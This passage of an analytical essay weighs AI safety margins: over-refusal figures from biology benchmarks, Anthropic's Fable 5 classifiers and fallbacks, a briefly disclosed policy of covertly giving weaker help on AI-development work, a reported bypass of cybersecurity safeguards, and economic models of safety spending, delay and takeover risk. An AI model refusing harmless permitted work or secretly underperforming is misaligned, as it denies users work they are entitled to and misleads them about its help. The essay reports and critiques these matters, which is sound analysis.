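*J* also gives both error rates equal weight, although a needless refusal and a dangerous answer can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a company receives a million biology requests, ten of them from people who could turn an answer into a weapon. At the dual-use rates in the table, Grok 4.20 would answer about two of the ten and refuse 30,000 harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.7 would answer none of the ten and refuse 766,000 harmless requests. If a needless refusal costs a user $10, Claude's extra refusals cost about $7.4 million, or $4 million per dangerous answer prevented. At $14.2 million per death, Claude would be the better choice despite its much lower *J* if at least one in 35,000 dangerous answers led to an attack that killed 10,000 people.

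This argument doesn't help justify the change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, however. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use and openly harmful prompt in the test, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that, and it refused more than twice as many harmless prompts. But Weidener and colleagues didn't test requests disguised to get past the safeguards, and a wider margin might catch more of those.

Most of the Claude refusals probably came from a filter, since 99.8% had the same stated reason, safety policy, as if the system were using a few stock replies. The filter seems to have screened for more than the names of dangerous organisms. For harmless human proteins, the Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. They apparently treated designing something as riskier than describing it, a reasonable but crude distinction.

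Refusal counts also leave out partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro partly answered 64% of the dual-use prompts, adding warnings or leaving things out. Weidener and colleagues haven't yet examined whether those answers would help an attacker, so we can't say whether they are a sensible compromise or a failure.

### Routine work and concealed hazards

Wintermute and colleagues tested models as agents that could open files, use tools and work through a problem in many steps. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that hid a hazard in the attached data. The team ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that ran it.

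The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than those with concealed hazards. A system that refused 74% of the routine tasks and 62% of the hazardous ones would have a *J* of −0.12, so it would do slightly better if it reversed every decision.

Across the configurations, the two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the surface text triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because it would also be high if every company recognised hazards equally well but some were stricter and refused more of everything. The better evidence is that routine tasks, which contained more alarming words, drew more refusals than tasks that were actually dangerous.

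The comparison is also deliberately difficult for the filters, because the experts wrote the hazardous tasks to get past surface-level screening. The results therefore don't measure how often a filter would miss an ordinary request for help with a weapon. Wintermute and colleagues chose the routine tasks to measure how strict each system is, and they don't regard those tasks as perfectly safe.

Letting the model think about the request might help, because most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model had done any work. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. When the researchers told the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. But in one such configuration GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of the routine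 tasks, so some of the gain may have come from a greater tendency to refuse any task. The filters also blocked so many requests that few cases remained for measuring the effect.

Over-refusal matters more for agents because one refusal can stop a long job. If an analysis has ten harmless steps and the system refuses 5% of such steps at random, only about 60% of the analyses will finish (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

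Both teams have a commercial interest in the result. Weidener and colleagues work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, and the lead contacts for the study by Wintermute and colleagues work for American Wetware and LatchBio. These firms serve biologists, who would gain from looser safeguards. Weidener and colleagues published the 141 prompts in RefusalBench, so outsiders can check them. Wintermute and colleagues published only two of their tasks, for understandable security reasons, so readers have to trust their judgement about which work is routine.

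### June 2026: Claude Fable 5 launches with a wide margin

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems, while the public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Anthropic had considered models of this class too dangerous for general release, mainly because they were good at finding weaknesses in software.

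Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" in much the same sense as in the fuel tank example. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than at any earlier launch. In biology it went further and blocked almost everything, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

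When a classifier blocked a request, the system passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This "fallback", as Anthropic calls it, is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. The user loses the difference in quality between the two models' answers, which may be nothing for a question about cell walls and large for a problem in drug design.

The safeguards left more than 95% of sessions unaffected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the tasks in another test, which gave it long agent tasks. These figures are compatible because a safeguard that affects fewer than one session in twenty overall can still affect nearly every session of a biologist.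 An average over all users is therefore a poor measure of the harm the safety margin does.

Complaints began at once. Anthropic had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* noted, but it sent questions about biology and chemistry to an older model. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

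Anthropic defends the wide margin on the grounds that it allowed an earlier release. Waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists lost nothing by the earlier release, because they would have been using Opus either way, while programmers and other users gained a better model. If delay was the only alternative, the wide margin was clearly the better choice.

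Anthropic may have had another alternative. It could perhaps have exempted basic health and teaching questions before the launch, though outsiders can't easily know how long that would have taken. The defence also justifies only a temporary margin. Once the company has had time to improve the classifier, the defence gets weaker every month that the margin stays wide.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

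The angriest complaints were about a different safeguard. In the 319-page document that accompanied the model, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with some work on developing advanced AI, without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage".

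Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation at length. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives.

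So the hidden safeguard was a way of keeping the margin narrow. But secrecy makes each false positive more harmful. Someone who gets a visible refusal can try another model, while someone who gets a deliberately poor answer may rely on it. Users also can't report errors that they don't know about, which leaves the company to judge its own accuracy. Anthropic seems to have been right to give up the secrecy, even though it warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers. (Willison welcomed the change but would rather the company dropped this restriction altogether.)

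### The export-control order

On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everybody.

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Its legal grounds were the government's powers over emerging technologies and over exports that foreign military intelligence might use, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm considers the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department had previously advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which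 has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

The government gave its reasons piecemeal afterwards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Officials believed the method gave users the full hacking abilities of the more powerful version. An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had shown "recklessness" by not taking the problem seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said officials had first demanded, without giving any details, that it withdraw the model within 90 minutes.

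In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". No other department had reviewed it, and Kessler said the law didn't require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic describes the danger differently. It found that many weaker models could find the same software flaws. One finding included a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model the company tried could produce that too. By this account, the researchers had entered the safety margin but had not reached the dangerous abilities beyond it, as if someone had filled the fuel tank to 8.5 metres without spilling anything. But these are Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a strong interest in getting the order lifted.

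The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

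Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### August: a narrower margin in biology

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. This kind of classifier learns from written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful and dual-use requests.

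Raising the threshold would have meant more false negatives, but a classifier that better separates dangerous requests from harmless ones can reduce false positives without missing more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic says its new classifier does this, and the rewritten rules make that plausible. But the 85% refers to fallbacks in the company's own tests. To confirm that the new version is as protective as the old one, outsiders would also need to know how many dangerous requests each version missed.

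The change mostly helped students, doctors with clinical questions, and people who wanted to understand a laboratory result or a symptom. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. The remaining fallbacks affect the people who could do the most with the model, so the lost benefit has probably shrunk by much less than 85%.

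### What Anthropic found in September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes five cases of worrying biological research that passed through its systems. In one, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In another, a researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block that kind of work, so the researcher used two weak models, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical.

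These cases partly support the wide margin. They suggest that people doing dangerous research want help from AI, and that classifiers can at least limit them to less useful models. But these people were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. The company also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos. Andrew Weber, who read the report before its release, was much less cautious, describing "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

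In two of the other cases, a better classifier would probably not be enough, because the company has to know something about the person asking. The researchers were studying venoms and toxins, largely with the stated aim of finding medicines, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from designing new molecules. The same design work could lead to a painkiller or a poison, so a stricter threshold would block more medical research, while a looser one would let more dangerous work through.

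Refusing also achieves less when another model will answer. One group whose requests Claude refused turned to a more permissive model from another company. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 2026) describes a harmless question about how saponin, a soap-like substance from plants, breaks open human cells in medical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and so did four models that anyone can download, two of which gave better answers than Opus 5. This was a single question, marked by one expert, but the refusal can't have kept the information from anybody.

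### Access for verified professionals

Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities was through programmes for trusted users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude models, including Mythos, with safeguards that allow more biology. Anthropic is also working with the US government on a programme to use Mythos-class models in life-science research, and has enrolled the first participants, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Fable models still block professional biology and drug development for users outside these programmes. Fable 5.1, released in September, kept biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

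A company that verifies its users are scientists should expect a smaller share of their requests to be dangerous. Suppose a classifier blocks 20% of harmless professional requests and 90% of dangerous ones. If one request in 100,000 from the public is dangerous, the classifier blocks about 22,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops. If verification cuts that share to one in 10 million, the ratio rises to about 2.2 million to one. A safety margin that makes sense for the public could therefore be far too wide for verified scientists.

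The company has to verify that a user is a scientist, because anyone can type that they are one. When Weidener and colleagues told models that the user was a qualified researcher doing approved work, the Claude models they tested still refused every dual-use prompt.

But a job title is not enough either. The people in Anthropic's five cases were real scientists, some backed by credible institutions, and might well have passed a check of their qualifications. A useful check would have to cover the project, the institution and the funding. That takes staff and time, and could easily become symbolic compliance. It also favours large, well-known laboratories over students, small companies and scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

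### A ratchet or a margin that narrows?

So far, the biology safeguards have loosened rather than ratcheted tighter. Anthropic set a wide margin when it knew little about how people would use the model, said at the time that the margin was too wide for many users, and narrowed it two months later. Unlike a nuclear regulator, an AI company loses customers when it refuses harmless requests, and biologists can compare its answers with a competitor's for a few dollars.

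Refusals of harmless biology prompts more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, with no measured gain. Opus 5.5 refused a question that Opus 5 had answered. According to the notice shown to the user, Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. A more capable model may need a wider safety margin because the possible loss is larger, but that doesn't mean it should refuse questions that an older model already answers well. If the company starts each new model with a wide margin and narrows it only after complaints, users of the newest model will always face a margin that is too wide.

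The coding classifier of July looks much more like a ratchet. Anthropic added it after an incident, under pressure from officials who would be blamed for an attack but not for programmers' lost time. According to the company, the incident exposed nothing that weaker models couldn't do. If the officials were right that users could reach the model's full hacking abilities, the classifier was a necessary repair. But Anthropic says government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes the repair look less urgent, though this is the company's report of the testers' opinion.

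Whatever Anthropic's reason for adding the classifier, loosening it is now risky for the company. Anthropic promised to reduce the classifier's false positives, as it had earlier promised for biology. But if it loosens the classifier and someone then finds another way past it, the government can reimpose the controls. Under the earlier controls, the company could not offer Fable 5 to anyone for almost three weeks. The risk of leaving the classifier too strict is that it annoys some programmers. Publishing the false-positive rate for ordinary coding every few months would show which of the two risks the company is responding to.

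## How much AI safety spending and delay would be too much

If a classifier blocks too many harmless requests, a biologist can switch to another company's model. Society has no alternative if AI development as a whole goes wrong, so governments and voters also have to choose a safety margin. They can create that margin by spending money on safety or by delaying development.

Spending on alignment research, outside testing and better security need not postpone anything. Anthropic's classifiers may even have allowed an earlier release. A delay postpones the benefits of AI along with its dangers. So someone can consistently believe that the world spends far too little on AI safety and that a long pause would be a mistake.

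### Jones's model of spending

The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to covid, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk that AI will kill everyone is at least that high. Jones admits that nobody showed 4% was the right amount, so the comparison is only a starting point.

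American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000). But a safety budget can't simply buy the risk away, so Jones models how far spending would reduce it. If a country spends a total of *X* years' GDP, the remaining risk is

risk = *δ* × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)^*X*]

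Here *δ* is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of that share that spending one year's entire GDP would remove. Jones's main case sets *δ* at 1% and both *φ* and *ξ* at one half. Spending a year's GDP would then cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's would cut it to 0.625%. Jones also assumes the danger arrives in ten years and gives no weight to future generations.

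On these assumptions, he found that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third.

The zeros come from cases where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Roughly, Jones's rule is to spend nothing if

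*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1

where *T* is the number of years of spending and *W* is the most that people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case *W* is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It drops below 1 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is five times less effective.

However, the spending in Jones's main result costs more than it is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 per person, and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The cost is also far more than the 0.6 years' GDP that people would pay to remove all of the removable risk. The March 2025 draft seems to use ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk but only one year to calculate the cost. If both calculations use all ten years, *T* drops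 out of the rule, the product falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount to spend in the main case is zero.

| Assumptions | Jones's best share of GDP per year | Best share if all ten years count as a cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk (main case) | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| 1% risk, with some weight on future people | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 10% risk | – | 15.8% |
| 1% risk, cheap early gains | – | 1.7% |

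*The third row counts as many future people as are alive today. In the last row, the first 1% of a year's GDP removes a tenth of the removable risk. The right-hand column uses Jones's equations with the full cost.*

So Jones's figure of 15.8% holds only if the risk is 10%, not 1%. The last row probably matters most. In Jones's main case, spending the first 1% of a year's American GDP, about $290 billion, removes only 0.7% of the removable risk. That seems too pessimistic, because people usually find some cheap and effective measures first, and a safety classifier that adds 1% to computing costs may be one of them. If $290 billion removed a tenth of the removable risk, spending 1.7% of GDP a year would be worthwhile. Jones's broader conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified, could therefore still be right, but it depends on how much risk the spending would remove, which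 nobody has measured.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) arrive at an even larger figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid a 1% risk, and call the present underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". But the 10% is for removing the risk completely, so it is a ceiling on what safety could be worth. It doesn't measure what a government's next billion dollars would achieve.

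### What people actually spend

A column in the Indian newspaper DT Next put actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. If that means 0.03% of 1% of American GDP, or of $290 billion, actual spending is about $90 million a year. Any such estimate depends on what counts as safety work, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Suppose the United States spent another $90 million a year on AI safety for ten years. That would cost about $2.65 per American. At $10 million per life, it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of everyone dying by one in four million. Total spending is unlikely to be so large already that more money couldn't achieve this. A much more plausible problem is that a government could waste the extra money on audits and documents that protect nobody.

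### When waiting pays

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned about human extinction for more than two decades, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues against long delays in launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases of old age that such a system might cure. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

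He counts only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once would then lengthen the average life if the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

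But the choice isn't between launching now and never launching, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk of a fatal launch and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1 in 40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). Bostrom's model implies that waiting is worthwhile as long as

*r* × *p* > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁

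The left side is how much the risk falls in a year, and the right side is a person's chance of dying that year when a launch would have saved them.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. In the first year the risk falls by about 5 percentage points, while the delay itself lowers each person's chance of survival by about 1.2 points, so waiting is clearly better. After 9.4 years the risk is down to 19%. Another year's delay would cut the risk by about 2 points but also lower each person's chance of survival by about 2 points, so this is the best time to launch.

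| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

*Calculated from Bostrom's formula, without discounting later years of life.*

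Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, only a short delay is needed.

Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing towards superintelligence. That reading is fair for the years before anyone can build it. Once someone can, Bostrom, whose slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", often favours a pause of a few months or years, because he expects safety research to go fastest when researchers have the actual system to study.

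This argument depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. With it, if the risk is 10%, a year's delay has to cut that risk by about 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, a cut of 0.6 points is enough.

### Future generations and irreversible mistakes

Bostrom's choice to count only living people matters even more. Extinction would keep everyone who might have lived later from being born, whereas a delay would only make them wait for the benefits. In the example that led to a delay of 9.4 years, giving all future generations together the same weight as the people alive now raises the best delay to 17 years and lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to 8%. Giving them ten times that weight raises the delay to 39 years and lowers the acceptable risk to below 1%.

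Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future people. The essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to accepting concrete harm to living people for speculative benefits in the far future.

The calculation may not represent what living people want. Commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that counting only their own years leaves out both wishes. He added that a surgical patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas here a planner would decide for everybody. Another commenter observed that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this view all things considered,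 but thinks it deserves some weight alongside others.

Delaying superintelligence unnecessarily is also an easier mistake to correct than launching it too soon. If a government imposes a delay and then learns that the risk was small, it can end the delay. That would be too late for people who died in the meantime, but everyone else would still benefit. If a company launches a superintelligence that kills everyone, nobody is left to correct the mistake. This is a good reason to wait when more evidence is coming, and in one version of Bostrom's model the launch date depends on the results of safety tests.

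Delays can also be hard to reverse. Bostrom warns that a brief pause could become a permanent ban, or push the work into military programmes and less careful countries. If computer chips kept improving during the pause, AI might also advance suddenly and dangerously once the pause ended.

Existing systems would also remain dangerous during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while its current AI still poses some danger each month. If safety research achieves nothing in that time, the pause only adds risk. If current systems carried a 0.1% monthly risk of catastrophe, an unproductive six-month pause would add about 0.6 percentage points of risk. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore be able to explain what people would do during it.

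### Christiano's warning and the fear of bad laws

Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, said in a lecture in Toronto that November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) gives the full definition. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026).

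Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. According to Patel's (2026) summary of the argument in *Paul Christiano*, China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while the companies were still developing it. The companies could not then slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

If Christiano's 10% estimate is right and a takeover would kill everyone, cutting the risk by 2.2 percentage points would justify a year's pause, even on Bostrom's terms. Better security might achieve that. But the 10% is one expert's judgement, and Christiano thinks people might survive a takeover. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reported that he also told the public that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If he is right,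 AI has too little protection, the opposite of the problem that critics of nuclear regulation describe.

Other people worry that governments will write bad rules that they can't repeal. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes the dangers of AI seriously but shares some of this concern. He has argued for starting with laws that make companies disclose what they do, because overly prescriptive laws could become "safety theater" and are hard to undo. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replied that this was naive given his own prediction that powerful AI was only one or two years away. On that timetable, a government that spent two years collecting evidence might finish too late to use it.

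In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the leading AI companies to slow down deliberately. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the call, and that the White House pushed back. A voluntary slowdown is easier to reverse than a law, but a company can also abandon it more easily when a rival gets ahead.

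### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think AI companies and many of their critics focus too much on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but people and organisations to adapt more slowly, which will limit how fast AI changes society. They want a broad set of defences, including alignment, and consider resilience the most neglected. This is close to Wildavsky's position, although they also want serious reform of existing institutions.

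In their example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers make them faster. If trials are the bottleneck, delaying superintelligence by a year may postpone cures by much less than a year, and Bostrom's formula overstates the harm of waiting. A government could also save lives by improving trials now, whatever it decides about AI.

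Resilience also helps against many dangers, including ones that nobody has predicted. A hospital that can cope with an AI-designed virus can also cope with a natural one. But resilience helps only if people can still recover, which a takeover of the kind Christiano describes would prevent. Relying mainly on resilience therefore makes sense only if such a takeover is unlikely, or at least slow enough for people to stop.

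### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union has had a more ordinary dispute about the cost of AI rules. Its AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies must manage the risks, document how the system works and make sure people can oversee it. Many of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

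The European Commission argued for the delay partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Digital rights groups objected that it weakened people's protection. The cost of the rules was also disputed. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to a typical high-risk system costing €170,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, put the cost for a small company at up to €400,000. Much of the difference depends on whether the company already has a quality management system or has to build one.

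A delay of 16 months seems reasonable if companies would otherwise have to do the work twice, like the nuclear builders who chipped out new concrete when the rules changed. But waiting harms job applicants and borrowers, who will rarely find out that a faulty system turned them down. We can also learn little about catastrophic risk from the dispute, because the Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

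### Where the nuclear comparison holds

The incentives that produced the nuclear ratchet exist in AI too. Officials can expect blame for an AI-assisted attack, but not for a drug that researchers never discovered. In June 2026, the US government in effect took Fable 5 away from everyone for almost three weeks, without giving its reasons in the order. A law that named a particular safeguard could also stay in force after the reason for that safeguard was gone.

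American utilities needed a federal permit to build a reactor, whereas American AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. The AI industry has few binding rules. It could still end up with too many, but it makes little sense to treat it as though it already has.

Mistakes in AI rules should also be easier to notice and fix. Changing a half-built reactor was slow and expensive, whereas Anthropic retrained its biology classifier within two months. Users notice a needless refusal within seconds, but researchers took decades to estimate the losses from nuclear delays and still disagree about them.

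A severe nuclear accident can cost hundreds of billions of dollars and force hundreds of thousands of people to move, but most of the world carries on and engineers can study what went wrong. The worst AI accident might leave no one to study it, and that risk justifies a wider safety margin than a reactor needs. A margin for AI is also harder to check. The world's reactors have run for thousands of years in total, and a reactor changes little from year to year. AI companies replace their models every few months, so one model's safety record is weak evidence about the next model.

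This makes an AI ratchet hard to recognise. When regulators kept tightening the rules for reactors of the same basic design, critics could fairly ask what had become more dangerous. A new AI model may be more dangerous than the last one, so tighter rules may only preserve the existing safety margin. To tell the difference, a regulator could keep testing older models under the rules written for them, and relax those rules when tests show the danger was smaller than people had feared.
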